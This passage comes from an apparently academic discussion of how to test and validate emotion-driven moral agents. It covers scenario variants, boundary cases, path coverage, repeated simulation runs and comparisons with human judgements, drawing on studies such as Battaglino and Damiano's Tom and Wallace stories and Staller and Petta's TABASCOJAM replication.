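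The recorded emotions should change too, even when Tom's choice doesn't. In the original story, Tom feels joy at regaining his post, pride at restoring justice and shame at his lack of pity. The joy and pride combine into gratification. If he doesn't regain the post, he should feel only pride and shame. A program that still records gratification has probably attached the emotion to revenge itself.

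Changing one feature at a time can mislead a tester when either of two motives would be enough. Suppose the post has an importance of 8. If Pier had won it fairly and told no lies, justice would not be at stake, but revenge would still score 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. Tom therefore takes revenge whether the tester removes only the post or only the injustice. A tester who tried only these two changes might conclude that neither motive matters. The tester also needs a variant that removes both, in which revenge scores −7.5 and Tom lets the matter go. With an importance of 5, the injustice is necessary and the post is not. The post's importance, which the paper does not give, therefore affects Tom's motive but not his choice.

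Battaglino and Damiano generated two lines of behaviour for each scenario by changing the priorities, and only one matched what the character did in the source. Participants, however, judged each character with a single scale of values. Asking a second group about Tom with Pity at 9.0 would have shown whether people's expectations change at the same point as the model's behaviour.

### Small differences and irrelevant ones

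The four variants in the table are too far from the point where the decision changes to reveal a small error. A program that overstated joy by a tenth would get all of them right. To catch that error, a tester needs a boundary case, in which the options score almost the same. With Pity at 9.0 and the post at 0.48, revenge should score −0.02 and Tom should let the matter go. The faulty program calculates the joy as 0.528, scores revenge at +0.028 and chooses it.

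Boundary cases are good for finding programming errors but poor for comparing an agent with people. People cannot tell whether their pity is 8.98 or 9.0, and participants will probably split when two options are nearly equal, so disagreement with the model in such cases is weak evidence against it. Clear cases are more useful for this comparison, along with a range of intermediate cases that shows roughly where opinion changes.

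Some changes to a scenario should not affect the agent's choice or emotions, such as replacing Tom with Anna or mentioning the backpack before the newspaper. Reversing the order in which the program lists its plans should not affect them either. Nor should doubling every priority and every goal's importance, since the same plan still has the highest score when all the scores are doubled. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for these tests, and only has to check that the two runs agree. Splitting Wallace's refusal into two steps is a test of this kind, and the published formulas fail it.

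Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Changing Pier from a classmate to a brother may make family loyalty relevant, even if it looks like a change of label. Adding one point to every priority can change the choice if one plan violates two values and the other violates one, although it looks as harmless as doubling every priority.

These transformations matter little for a program that receives its situations as lists of values, goals and effects, because it does not use names in its calculation. They matter more for agents built on language models, whose answers may vary with the wording of a prompt. For the value-based agent, Wallace's garden and Ophelia's castle are nearly the same input, since both characters must violate either honesty or loyalty. Battaglino and Damiano also describe Mark's choice between New York and Italy as very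 similar to Wallace's. Three stories can therefore give a program fewer than three distinct tests. For the same reason, a scenario used in tuning does not count as held out after it is renamed.

### Making the scenarios harder

In *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, Kennedy (2022) recommends starting experiments with simplified scenarios, then making them more complex or replacing them with radically different ones. If the tester adds one complication at a time, a new failure probably comes from the latest addition. The tester could add at least five complications to Tom's story.

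The simplest addition to the scenario is another value. If humiliating Pier would also embarrass a friend who works on the newspaper, Loyalty counts against it as well as Pity, and the tester can check whether the program adds the two together as the formulas require. The next simplest addition is an uncertain outcome. Tom may humiliate Pier and still not get the post, so the score has to depend on probabilities.

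The third kind of scenario tests false beliefs. Suppose somebody else spread the lies and Tom wrongly blames Pier. Tom should still take revenge and feel pride, because the agent can only judge the situation as it believes it to be. A tester who marked this as a moral failure would be blaming Tom's values for a factual mistake. The scenario becomes more revealing when Tom learns the truth. The designers need to have decided whether he should then feel shame about his own injustice, and whether the program can recognise an old action as the cause of a violation it has only just discovered.

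The fourth complication is time. Tom felt anger and reproach when Pier took his post, and in the model these emotions decay. Their decay doesn't affect his decision, however, because the formulas for expected emotional reward contain only the emotions he anticipates, not his present anger. If he finds the backpack a year later and still believes that justice is at stake, he takes revenge just as readily as he would after a day. People do sometimes cool off, so a scenario with a delay would check an assumption that none of the three published stories tests. Schaat's agents differ in that their current anger influences whether they beat a rival.

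Repeated encounters are the hardest to handle. If Pier has the same values as Tom and regards the humiliation as unjust, he will retaliate. That puts Tom's sense of justice at stake again, and revenge again scores at least +1.0. The two boys could keep retaliating indefinitely while each acts as specified, and a tester could not detect the feud from any single episode.

### How many scenarios are enough

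The number of possible scenarios grows quickly. If an agent has four values, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them. If the tester also includes three levels for a plan's chance of success and two yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone is watching and whether the victim is a friend, there are 24 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 scenarios. A program can easily run that many, but people can't judge them all. With ten values, there are 3,628,800 rankings even before other features are included.

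A common way to run fewer tests is to cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. Each ranking must then appear at least once with each chance of success, which takes 24 × 3 = 72 cases. Those 72 are enough, because the tester can vary the two yes-or-no features within them so that all the other pairs appear as well. However, a fault that appears only with a particular ranking, a particular chance of success and nobody watching has an even chance of being missed, since the 72 cases contain only half of the 144 such combinations. If the fault also requires the victim to be a friend, the cases contain only a quarter of the possible combinations.

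Testing all 288 cases would still leave gaps, because the order of the values doesn't show how far apart their priorities are. Tom ranks Justice above Pity whether the priorities are 8.5 and 7.5 or 8.5 and 1.0, but adding a minor value against revenge might change his decision in the first case and not in the second. Each order therefore needs at least one version with the priorities close together and one with them far apart.

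The count so far covers only starting conditions, but an agent can also take many paths from the same start. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the paths through a BDI program, where a path is one possible sequence of successful and failed actions. One of their examples has a single goal and two plans, one with three actions and one with two. The first could be Max's plan to steal (wait for Mary to leave, open the drawer, take the sweet) and the second his plan to ask (find Mary, ask her). If any action can fail and Max gives up after a failure, there are four paths through stealing and three through asking, seven in all. If he can start with either plan and tries the other when that one fails, there are 19.

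This ability to recover from failure increased the number of paths much more than Winikoff and Cranefield had expected. For a program with 21 goals, two plans for each goal and 62 actions, the formulas give 6.33 × 10¹² paths that succeed and 1.82 × 10¹³ that fail. At a million tests a second, running them all would take about nine months. They conclude that testing a whole BDI program in this way is likely infeasible.

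They count whole paths because an agent's history can affect both what it does next and the moral character of its actions. If Max steals a sweet after Mary has refused him, he overrides an explicit no, which he doesn't do if he steals it straight away. A test of stealing on its own cannot show whether the agent distinguishes between these cases.

In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) considers the weaker requirement that tests take every branch of the program at least once. The same program then needs 141 tests, which is feasible but still more than the maximum of 122 for a conventional program of the same size with a realistic amount of error handling. BDI programs needed more tests than this kind of maximum at three of the four program sizes Winikoff reports. But covering every branch is generally considered a minimum, and Winikoff accepts that there are arguments for covering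 whole paths when a system is sensitive to its history.

Both measures have a more basic limitation for emotion-driven agents. Covering a path doesn't mean covering the values of the variables along it, as Winikoff and Cranefield point out. Two tests would cover both of Wallace's branches, one in which he gives Charlie the key and one in which he refuses, but neither would reveal that a longer plan reduces his shame. Much of these agents' moral behaviour depends on numbers, so path coverage can supplement contrast pairs and boundary cases but can't replace them.

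If nobody can list the paths in advance, a tester can estimate how many there are. *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers AI agents whose behaviour varies between runs, uses a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If many paths have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The estimate is the number of different paths observed, plus the square of the number seen exactly once divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If a set of runs produces 20 different paths, of which eight appeared once and four appeared twice, the estimated total is 20 + 64 ÷ 8 = 28, so the tests have covered about 71 per cent. The estimate is likely to be too low if some paths are extremely rare, and a serious moral failure may well be one of them.

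A perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent has a chance of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, of passing 60 tests out of 60. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a tester who sees that result can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 5 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent would take about 300 passes without a failure.

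This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester drew them at random from the situations the claim covers. Running a deterministic program 60 times on Tom's original story amounts to one test. Sixty scenarios that the designers chose because they were interesting are not a random sample, though they may be useful for finding faults. If all 60 concern children and sweets, the 5 per cent limit applies only to situations of that kind, and not to how often the agent would fail in a burning building.

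## Groups of agents: repeated runs and changed parameters

An agent that passes every test on its own can still surprise its designers in a group, because the other agents create the situations it faces. For example, the boys Tom and Pier each follow their specification, but together they feud endlessly. Small differences at the start, such as who stands next to whom, can also lead to different outcomes, so a single run shows only one possible outcome.

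A pattern in the group may also have nothing to do with moral emotion. If simulated people in a burning building stop beside somebody who has fallen, they may do so out of pity or because a movement rule keeps them from walking into each other. Agents may share food to avoid guilt or because sharing benefits them. To find the cause, a tester has to repeat the simulation, change its settings and compare the results with those of a group without emotions.

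### Repeated runs and their spread

A simulation that involves chance takes its random numbers from a generator, whose starting number, called the seed, fixes the whole run. The tester repeats the simulation with different seeds, records them in order to replay any odd run, and reports the spread of the results as well as their average. Agents in the same run influence one another, so each run counts as one observation, and ten runs with 400 agents each provide ten independent results, not 4,000.

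The variation between runs is sometimes the main finding. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2024) let 100 agents eat from a shared resource, let evolution shape how mood affected the agents' appetite, and ran each condition 1,000 times. When agents only competed for food, nearly every population ended up eating as much as it could, and the variance between the populations' averages was 0.002. When agents could also punish anyone who ate more than they tolerated, the variance was 0.038, because different populations settled on different levels, which an overall average would have hidden. The researchers also gave the agents a dummy stimulus unconnected to anything in their world, which provides a baseline for links with mood that arise by chance.

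In *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) used repeated runs to check the emotion layer that later became part of the Trilogy crowd. Agents wander until a shock, such as a loud bang, surprises them, and the nearest agents are the most surprised. Nervous agents panic at a lower level of surprise than confident ones, so Headleand expected the nervous agents to run away and the confident ones to investigate. Headleand ran five mixtures of the two types 100 times each and counted the agents in each state five time steps after the shock. The last column of the table is calculated from the results for the two unmixed crowds.

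| Confident agents, as designed | Curious | Panicking | Neutral | Curious agents expected from the unmixed crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.44% | 98.15% | 0.41% | – |
| 25% | 29.17% | 69.64% | 1.19% | 24.78% |
| 50% | 53.37% | 44.28% | 2.35% | 48.13% |
| 75% | 74.26% | 24.02% | 1.72% | 71.47% |
| 100% | 94.81% | 3.95% | 1.24% | – |

The shares of curious and panicking agents are all within 5.72 percentage points of the design. This verifies that the setting does roughly what the designer wanted, but it doesn't validate the crowd as a model of people. Headleand had no human data to compare it with here, and asked observers for their judgement only in later studies. Panic and curiosity also aren't moral emotions.

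If the agents reacted independently, a crowd with equal numbers of each type should have about 48 per cent curious agents, halfway between the two unmixed crowds. It has 53 per cent, and the other two mixtures also have more curious agents than expected. This could be chance, or the agents could be affecting one another in a way that Headleand did not intend. The spread between runs would help to decide between these explanations, but Headleand reports only averages, and an average of 53 per cent could come from some crowds that mostly panicked and others that hardly did.

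### Reproducing an older result before extending it

Researchers who add emotions to a simulated group first need to know how the group behaves without them. *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) therefore began by rebuilding a 1995 study by Conte and Castelfranchi. Fifty agents look for 25 items of food on a grid of 100 squares. Finishing an item adds 20 to an agent's strength, each move subtracts 1, and an attack on an agent that is eating subtracts 4 from both agents. If the attacker is stronger, it gets the food.

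Blind agents attack anyone who is eating. Strategic agents attack only those no stronger than themselves. Normative agents do not attack an agent that is eating food it owns. Staller and Petta ran 100 matches of 2,000 rounds for each type. The table compares their results with the number of attacks in a 1998 replication by Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci. The figures after ± are standard deviations between matches, and inequality is the standard deviation of the agents' strength.

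| Agents | Attacks | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks in the 1998 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9,245 ± 710 | 4,027 | 1,723 | 9,235 ± 661 |
| Strategic | 4,684 ± 231 | 4,656 | 1,823 | 4,634 ± 248 |
| Normative | 1,474 ± 59 | 5,958 | 418 | 3,018 ± 76 |

Staller and Petta considered the replication successful because the relative results of the three types matched those from 1995, although the absolute numbers were much higher and nobody knew why. Kammler (2025) writes in *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* that researchers who compare two models usually look for the same trend and do not expect the exact numbers to match.

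Here that standard hides an important difference between the two replications. They agree closely on blind and strategic agents, but normative agents attack twice as often in one as in the other. The gap is at least 20 standard deviations, so it can't be chance. One possible cause is that the two programs differ in who owns food when it reappears elsewhere after being eaten. It would be best to find the cause before adding emotions to this norm.

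Staller and Petta then replaced the simple agents with TABASCOJAM, a BDI agent that appraises its situation. Its hunger, which is 8,000 minus its strength, is also the force of its impulse to attack someone who is eating. If the attack would violate the ownership norm, the program subtracts a fixed number from the impulse. This number represents the agent's concern about the norm, which stands for an emotion such as shame or guilt. The agent gives up the attack if the result is below zero. An agent with a strength of 2,500 has an impulse of 5,500, so it attacks an owner if its norm concern is 5,000 but not if the concern is 6,000.

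The researchers varied the norm concern from 0 to 8,000 in steps of 1,000 and kept everything else fixed. Agents should behave like the blind ones at 0 and like the normative ones at 8,000. They did, with 9,308 and 1,482 attacks respectively, and the differences from the first experiment were no larger than chance would produce. This is good evidence that the new program was correct at both ends of the scale.

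At the intermediate settings, the group's behaviour can be traced to the rule each agent follows. An agent starts to respect owners once its strength exceeds 8,000 minus its norm concern. With a norm concern of 6,000, this happens at a strength of 2,000. The average agent reaches that strength after about 1,000 rounds, and the number of attacks then starts to grow more slowly. Kammler uses the term trace validity for the requirement that the agents' behaviour, rather than implementation choices or bugs, explains the results.

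Inequality changes much more abruptly. It is still 1,413 at a norm concern of 7,000 but only 418 at 8,000. Staller and Petta explain that agents who ignore the norm at the start create differences in strength that later obedience hardly reduces. About three quarters of the total fall occurs between 7,000 and 8,000, so a tester would need to add settings in that range to see how inequality falls. Raising the norm concern from 0 to 1,000 reduces the average number of attacks by only 27, while the number in single matches varies by about 700. Establishing a difference that small would take more than 5,000 matches at each setting.

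None of this shows that the emotion matters. Agents would behave the same way without shame if they followed the rule "leave owners alone once your strength passes a certain limit". Staller and Petta had no human data with which to choose between the two descriptions.

### When the payoffs make the choice

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, added guilt to this game. They define it as the difference between how ideal the outcome is and how ideal it could have been if the player had acted differently:

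Guilt = ideality of the outcome − best ideality that the player could have achieved

Guilt is therefore zero or negative. The player chooses by payoff + c × guilt, where c is the player's guilt aversion. Gaudou and colleagues compared two measures of ideality: the sum of both players' payoffs, following the economist John Harsanyi, and the payoff of the worse-off player alone, following the philosopher John Rawls.

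| Partner | Player | Player's payoff | Guilt, Harsanyi | Guilt, Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The simulation contained one agent for every level of guilt aversion from 0 to 10 in increments of 0.1. It paired the agents at random for 5,000 steps, and each agent chose the best response to how often its current partner had cooperated before.

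On Harsanyi's measure, defecting always adds 1 to an agent's utility and subtracts c, its guilt aversion. Agents therefore cooperate if their guilt aversion is above 1 and defect if it is below 1, whatever their partner does. Gaudou and colleagues point out that learning about partners makes no difference here. Readers can work this out from the table, so the simulation mainly serves to verify the program.

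The result also depends on the payoffs, which the researchers could adjust but kept at their standard values. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 3.5 instead of 3. Exploiting a cooperator now gains 1.5 and causes guilt of 0.5, so only a guilt aversion above 3 prevents it. Defecting against a defector gains 1 and causes guilt of 1.5, so a guilt aversion above 0.67 is enough to prevent it. An agent with a guilt aversion of 2 then exploits partners who cooperate and cooperates with partners who defect, so its choice now depends on what it has learned about its partner. Varying guilt aversion alone could not reveal this, so testers should vary parameters together after varying them one at a time.

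On Rawls's measure, an agent feels guilty about cooperating with a defector because it has made itself the worse-off player. Many people would say the agent feels foolish rather than guilty. This guilt still protects the agent, because it cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate. Gaudou and colleagues report that guilt-averse agents earned more than others on this measure, but were exploited by the others on Harsanyi's. They conclude that Rawls's values are the ones that emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". But the agents don't reproduce and their guilt aversion never changes, so the simulation shows only which agents earn more in one particular population. The researchers left other populations to future work.

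They also ran 20 replications and saw no variability, even though the agents' first moves were random. This is hard to explain for Rawls's measure. If two agents both defect when they first meet, each expects the other to defect again, so its best response is to keep defecting forever. If both cooperate and are averse enough to guilt, they keep cooperating. With random first moves, both agents should defect first in about a quarter of pairs, and these pairs should differ between replications. Perhaps the program did not choose first moves as the paper describes, all the replications used the same seed, or the researchers compared only broad features of the results. A tester who finds no variability in a program with random choices should look for the reason before trusting the average.

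### Comparing with a group that has no emotions

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) made such a comparison in *Noe*, simulating 400 agents who need food from a shop that serves eight customers at a time. An agent can wait in the queue or push in, and it dies if its health runs out. Noe agents consider their own emotions, the emotions of those around them and the likely consequences of obeying or breaking the queueing norm. If one pushes in, onlookers direct negative emotions at it, making it feel something like shame or guilt.

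The researchers compared Noe agents with three other societies. Obedient agents always queue, and anarchic agents push in when they can't get food. Sanctioning agents reward and punish one another directly and learn from experience, but have no emotions. The researchers ran each society ten times for 3,000 steps.

| Society | Norm followed | Deaths | Average health | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
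| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.27 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.50 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.26 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.00 | 8.95 |

In the sanctioning society, 42 per cent of members died, which left more food and shorter queues for the rest. A tester who looked only at health and waiting time would therefore choose this society.

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions combined with emotions enforce norms better than sanctions alone. Noe agents reached a high level of compliance after about 100 steps, while sanctioning agents took about 1,500. However, sanctioning agents lack both emotions and the ability to consider consequences, and the researchers attribute the deaths in the sanctioning society partly to the latter. Death carries a reward of −500, while following or breaking the norm with the matching emotion carries only +1 or −1. Considering consequences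 may therefore have prevented more deaths than shame did.

Running one society with emotions but no foresight, and another with foresight but no emotions, would separate these causes. If the second did as well as Noe, emotions would be unnecessary for this result. The obedient society has no emotions and already comes close to Noe on every measure, so we cannot tell from the figures whether a group queues out of shame or because it has no other option. The comparison also matters because emotions may not increase compliance. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, found that emotions slightly reduced it among agents built on language models.

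The experiment is a partial explanation of how compliance might spread. Tzeng and colleagues based the onlookers' reactions on a psychological experiment about people who push into queues, but they did not validate the simulated results against human data from real queues.

### Many settings, one pattern

Critics can object that matching a pattern proves little because many different settings may produce it. In TABASCOJAM, for example, an agent starts to respect owners when its strength exceeds the hunger setting (8,000) minus its norm concern. If a tester raises both the hunger setting and the norm concern by 1,000, this threshold and every attack stay the same, provided that no agent becomes strong enough to stop being hungry. The tester therefore cannot work out how much the agents care about the norm from data on attacks alone.

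Different mechanisms can also produce similar results on some measures. In the 1998 replication, normative agents without emotions made 3,018 attacks and had an average strength of 5,585. Staller and Petta's emotional agents with a norm concern of 7,000 made 3,289 attacks and had an average strength of 5,408. The difference in mechanism showed up in inequality, which was 604 in the first group and 1,413 in the second, because the emotional agents ignored the norm until they had grown strong.

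This supports the usual reply to the objection, that a model should match several independent patterns at once. A setting that produces the right number of attacks by accident is unlikely to produce the right inequality as well. However, the number of attacks and average strength are not independent, because every attack reduces the combined strength of the two agents involved by 8 points. Normative agents in Staller and Petta's first experiment ended up 1,931 points stronger on average than blind ones, and the strength lost in the additional attacks accounts for about 1,240 of those points. A model that gets the number of attacks right will therefore get much of the difference in strength right too.

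Matching several patterns is still weak evidence if the designers adjusted the model to fit them all. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, found that language-model agents could reproduce one human experiment on punishment but needed an extra component to reproduce most of the effects in a second experiment, on gossip and exclusion. The first experiment alone would not have shown that anything was missing. It is therefore better to keep at least one pattern out of the tuning, as with a held-out scenario.

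For a crowd in a burning building, the designers could tune the agents to match how many people stop to help. They could then check whether the agents hesitate as long as real people do, and whether fewer of them stop when someone else is already helping. If pity is supposed to explain these patterns, switching it off while leaving the movement rules alone should make the match worse. The comparison figures would have to come from real evacuations or experiments with people. None of the four studies of emotional groups, by Headleand, Staller and Petta, Gaudou and colleagues, and Tzeng and colleagues, tested its results against such figures.

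## Comparing the agent's emotions and choices with people's expectations

The kind of human data missing from the group studies is easier to collect for a single agent in a single situation. A tester gives people and the agent the same story and the same ranking of values, asks what the character will do and feel, and compares the answers. Without the ranking, participants who put honesty above loyalty might disagree with the model about Wallace simply because their values differ from his. The tester also has to ask about emotions, because a participant who guesses between two actions will agree with the model half the time.

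Battaglino and Damiano ran this comparison online with 42 Italian adults, who read about Wallace, Tom and Mark in turn. A short text introduced each character, and a picture showed how he ranked his values. Participants had to pretend they were in an acting class and put themselves in the character's place. They chose one of two actions, picked the emotions that went with it from a list of twelve, and explained their reasons. The website then showed them the model's answer and gave them a score for matching it. At the end, they said which of the two values in each story they personally put first, so the researchers could check whether they had answered for the character or for themselves.

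### Agreement on the action

Overall, participants agreed with the model's choice of action 81 per cent of the time. The table shows agreement separately for participants who ranked the two values as the character did and for those who did not.

| Story | Model's choice | Agreement, same ranking as the character | Agreement, different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Gives Charlie the key | 69% | 64% |
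| Tom | Takes revenge on Pier | 82% | 81% |
| Mark | Stays in New York | 100% | 97% |

Wallace's story gives the cleanest result, because participants had not yet seen the model's answers. Of the participants, 29 handed over the key and 13 refused. (The percentages in the table imply 28 and 14, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) Guessing would have produced about 21 of each, so people tended to expect what the model predicts. But with so few participants, the true rate of agreement could be between about 54 and 81 per cent.

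By the third story, 41 of the 42 agreed with the model. This rise is hard to interpret because everyone read the stories in the same order and saw the model's answer after each one. They may have learned what earned a good score or become used to the task, or Mark's story may have a more obvious answer than Wallace's. Battaglino and Damiano noticed that participants came to understand how the game worked, and they recommend a random order for future experiments. That would separate the effect of the story from that of practice, but separating practice from feedback would also require a group that sees no answers until the end.

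Participants could have predicted the model's choice in all three stories by always picking the action that upholds the character's highest value, which is loyalty for Wallace, justice for Tom and happiness for Mark. The study therefore can't show that people's expectations follow the expected emotional reward rather than a simple ranking of values. The earlier variant in which giving Charlie the key also violates a minor value would distinguish between these explanations.

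The study also provides little evidence about the exact priorities, since participants saw a picture but no numbers. For the same reason, the paper's two conflicting priorities for Mark's Family value probably didn't affect the participants.

Participants' own values seem to have made little difference to their answers. Only one person disagreed with the model about Mark. That person made up 3 per cent of those who ranked the values differently from Mark, so that group must have had roughly 30 to 40 people. Most participants therefore put family above happiness themselves but still had Mark stay in New York. They were apparently answering for the character, although they had already seen two of the model's answers.

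### The pride that the model left out

Participants agreed less about emotions. The percentages for Tom cover only those who chose revenge.

| Story | Emotions the model produces | Other emotions participants often chose |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Shame 47% | Pride 26%, remorse 23% |
| Tom | Gratification 27%, pride 26%, joy 21%, shame 14% | Reproach 25%, anger 15% |
| Mark | Joy 45%, distress 31%, shame 26%, remorse 23% | Hope 33%, fear 23%, gratification 21% |

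The most common choice in each story supports Battaglino and Damiano's conclusion that participants agreed with the model's emotions, but fewer than half the participants chose shame for Wallace, the only emotion the model gives him. Even fewer chose it for Tom, whose revenge violates pity, and the researchers omit it from their list of emotions on which people and the model agreed. Reproach and anger are less of a problem for the model, because it gives Tom both when Pier first wrongs him. In Mark's case, participants explained that they hoped he would reunite the family or feared for its future, and the model made no such predictions.

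The most useful mismatch concerned Wallace's pride. In the model, he can't feel proud whichever action he chooses, because neither restores a violated value. Participants had a broader idea of pride. One was proud "for having acted in the right way", another of being loyal to the uncle, and a third of helping a friend. All three had preserved a value rather than restoring one.

Of the 11 participants (26 per cent) who chose pride, nine were among the 13 who refused Charlie the key and two were among the 29 who handed it over. This split is inferred from the reported Mann-Whitney result (U = 71), which no other division of the 11 would produce. The gap therefore mainly concerns refusal, the action that the model rejected. A tester who had asked only how Wallace feels after giving Charlie the key might have missed it.

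Adding this pride to the model would change some choices but not Wallace's. Each of his actions preserves one value by violating the other, so refusing would score 7.0 − 8.5 = −1.5 and giving the key would score 8.5 − 7.0 = +1.5. Max, however, can preserve honesty without violating any value by asking for the sweet. In the earlier example, he steals if honesty has a priority below 4, but anticipated pride at staying honest would lower this threshold to about 2.7. A missing emotion can therefore make an agent behave worse, as well as making its feelings less convincing.

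Battaglino and Damiano propose that the model should distinguish between restoring a violated value and preserving one that is threatened but still intact. The designers would also have to define when a value counts as threatened, or Max would feel proud every time he ate his own sweet. Battaglino and Damiano's *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters* applies an earlier version of the model to a Greek tragedy. That version came close to recognising pride in preserving a value, because it treated a value as at stake if the character merely expected a violation. In the tragedy, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to get wind for his fleet. She is still alive while he deliberates, but the plan to save her counts as restoring a value and so brings anticipated pride. Under that rule, Wallace would presumably also anticipate pride at refusing the key.

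Participants also attributed remorse to Wallace, for example for betraying his uncle, although the model requires a failed goal for remorse and he has none. Battaglino and Damiano suggest that people treat keeping to their standards as a goal in itself. Participants may also have used the word more broadly than the model does, since people commonly speak of remorse when they have done wrong, whether or not they have failed at anything. Asking participants to describe Wallace's feelings before showing them the list of emotions would help to decide between these explanations.

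### Emotions with and without values

Testers can also check whether moral emotions improve a model by comparing it with a version that has no values. Battaglino, Damiano and Lombardo (2014), in *Moral Values in Narrative Characters*, made this comparison for scenes from literature and concluded that characters without values have too narrow a range of emotions. Their comparison doesn't establish whether readers notice the difference.

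Battaglino and Damiano randomly assigned 20 people to two groups. Both groups read scenes from *Hamlet*, Émile Zola's *Thérèse Raquin* and two novels by Alexandre Dumas, along with the characters' emotions. One group saw all the emotions that the model produced, and the other saw only those related to goals. For example, when Ophelia lies to Hamlet, he feels anger, reproach and distress in the full version but only distress in the goal-only version. Participants rated how believable and complete the emotions were on five-point scales.

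The researchers again used the Mann-Whitney test, which here compares each of the ten people in one group with each of the ten in the other, making 100 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the version without values received the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A U of about 50 means values made no difference, and a U close to 0 means the version with values almost always received the higher rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if values made no difference.

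| Scene from | Completeness: U | Completeness: p | Believability: U | Believability: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet* | 19 | 0.01 | 6 | Below 0.001 |
| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | 13 | 0.003 | 19 | 0.012 |
| *Thérèse Raquin* | 33 | 0.185 | 32 | 0.133 |
| *The Vicomte of Bragelonne* | 6 | 0.001 | 45 | 0.6 |

Participants found emotions with values significantly more complete in three of the four scenes and significantly more believable in two. Battaglino and Damiano accept the hypothesis that emotions without values are less complete, but not that they are less believable, even though both differences are highly significant across the combined scenes. They point out that every emotion in the shorter list was also in the longer one, so participants may not have noticed what was missing. For example, a Hamlet who is only distressed is still believable, even if he should also be angry.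 In their conclusion, however, they write that participants seem to find emotions with values more believable.

The more cautious reading is better because the combined test treats 80 ratings as independent when they come from only 20 people. The completeness result is also doubtful because readers may consider any longer list more complete. To check this, the researchers could show a third group an equally long list that includes some wrong emotions, such as Hamlet's gratitude to Ophelia. If that group also rated this list as more complete than the short one was rated, the ratings would partly reflect length.

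### Imagined and felt emotions

In the studies of Wallace and Hamlet, the designers also prepared the test stories. *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) instead used situations from a clinical questionnaire about stress to test EMA, a model that derives emotions from an agent's beliefs, plans and goals. The questionnaire asks people to imagine a loss that is impending, or one that has already happened but might be reversed, and to say how they would feel and cope as the situation develops. EMA fully reproduced seven of the nine trends expected of healthy adults and partly reproduced the other two, although the researchers had built one of the seven into the test.

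EMA's clearest error was in sadness. According to the questionnaire, people should be sadder when a loss is looming, because they have less control over it. EMA's sadness was greater when the loss had already happened, because Gratch and Marsella equated sadness with the OCC model's "distress", which takes no account of control. As with Wallace's pride, the mismatch showed which judgement the model lacked. EMA's successes are harder to assess, because the researchers had considerable freedom in translating the situations into EMA's terms, including its probabilities.

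People who imagine a loss may also misjudge how they would feel. In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, participants therefore played the board game Battleship for money. Their opponent secretly worked for the researchers, watched the board through a hidden camera and controlled who won. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much winning mattered to them. The researchers compared how well several formulas predicted the strength of four emotions in 101 players. The table shows how much of the variation in the players' average ratings two of the formulas explained.

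| Formula | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies probability by importance | 80% | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| Adds probability and importance | 77% | 69% | 60% | 30% |

Formulas based on how much the probability had just changed did worse than predicting the same average rating every time. The results support multiplying, as Max's program does to calculate joy and distress. However, his program makes distress proportional to probability, whereas the players' sadness grew with roughly the cube of the probability of losing. An even chance of losing therefore added only about an eighth as much sadness as a certain loss, rather than the half that a proportional rule predicts. If anticipated distress follows the same curve, the program overestimates how much a moderate risk deters people. The Wallace study could not have detected this because it treated every plan as certain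 to succeed.

The experiment has limits as a test of moral agents. The researchers adjusted the formulas to fit averages for groups of players, so a good fit doesn't mean that the formulas can predict what one player feels. They also accept that players may have reported their beliefs about emotion rather than what they felt, or tried to make a good impression. Most importantly, they did not measure shame or pride. Applying the result to moral choices means assuming that emotions work the same way across different kinds of situation. Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, in *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested a version of this assumption by asking whether situations that people appraise in the same way produce the same emotions in two very different games. They report further support for appraisal theory.

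*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) makes the comparison in everyday life. A companion program estimated users' emotions from what they told it about their day, and the researchers compared these estimates with the users' own reports of the same moments. The correlation was 0.67 for pleasantness but only 0.24 for arousal (how calm or agitated the user felt). One participant said the program exaggerated her feelings. Without the appraisal step, the correlation for pleasantness was still 0.64, so appraisal added little. Arousal is not the same as the strength of an emotion, but its low correlation is a reason for caution with agents like Max, whose choice depends on whether he feels shame and how strongly.

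### Whose expectations count

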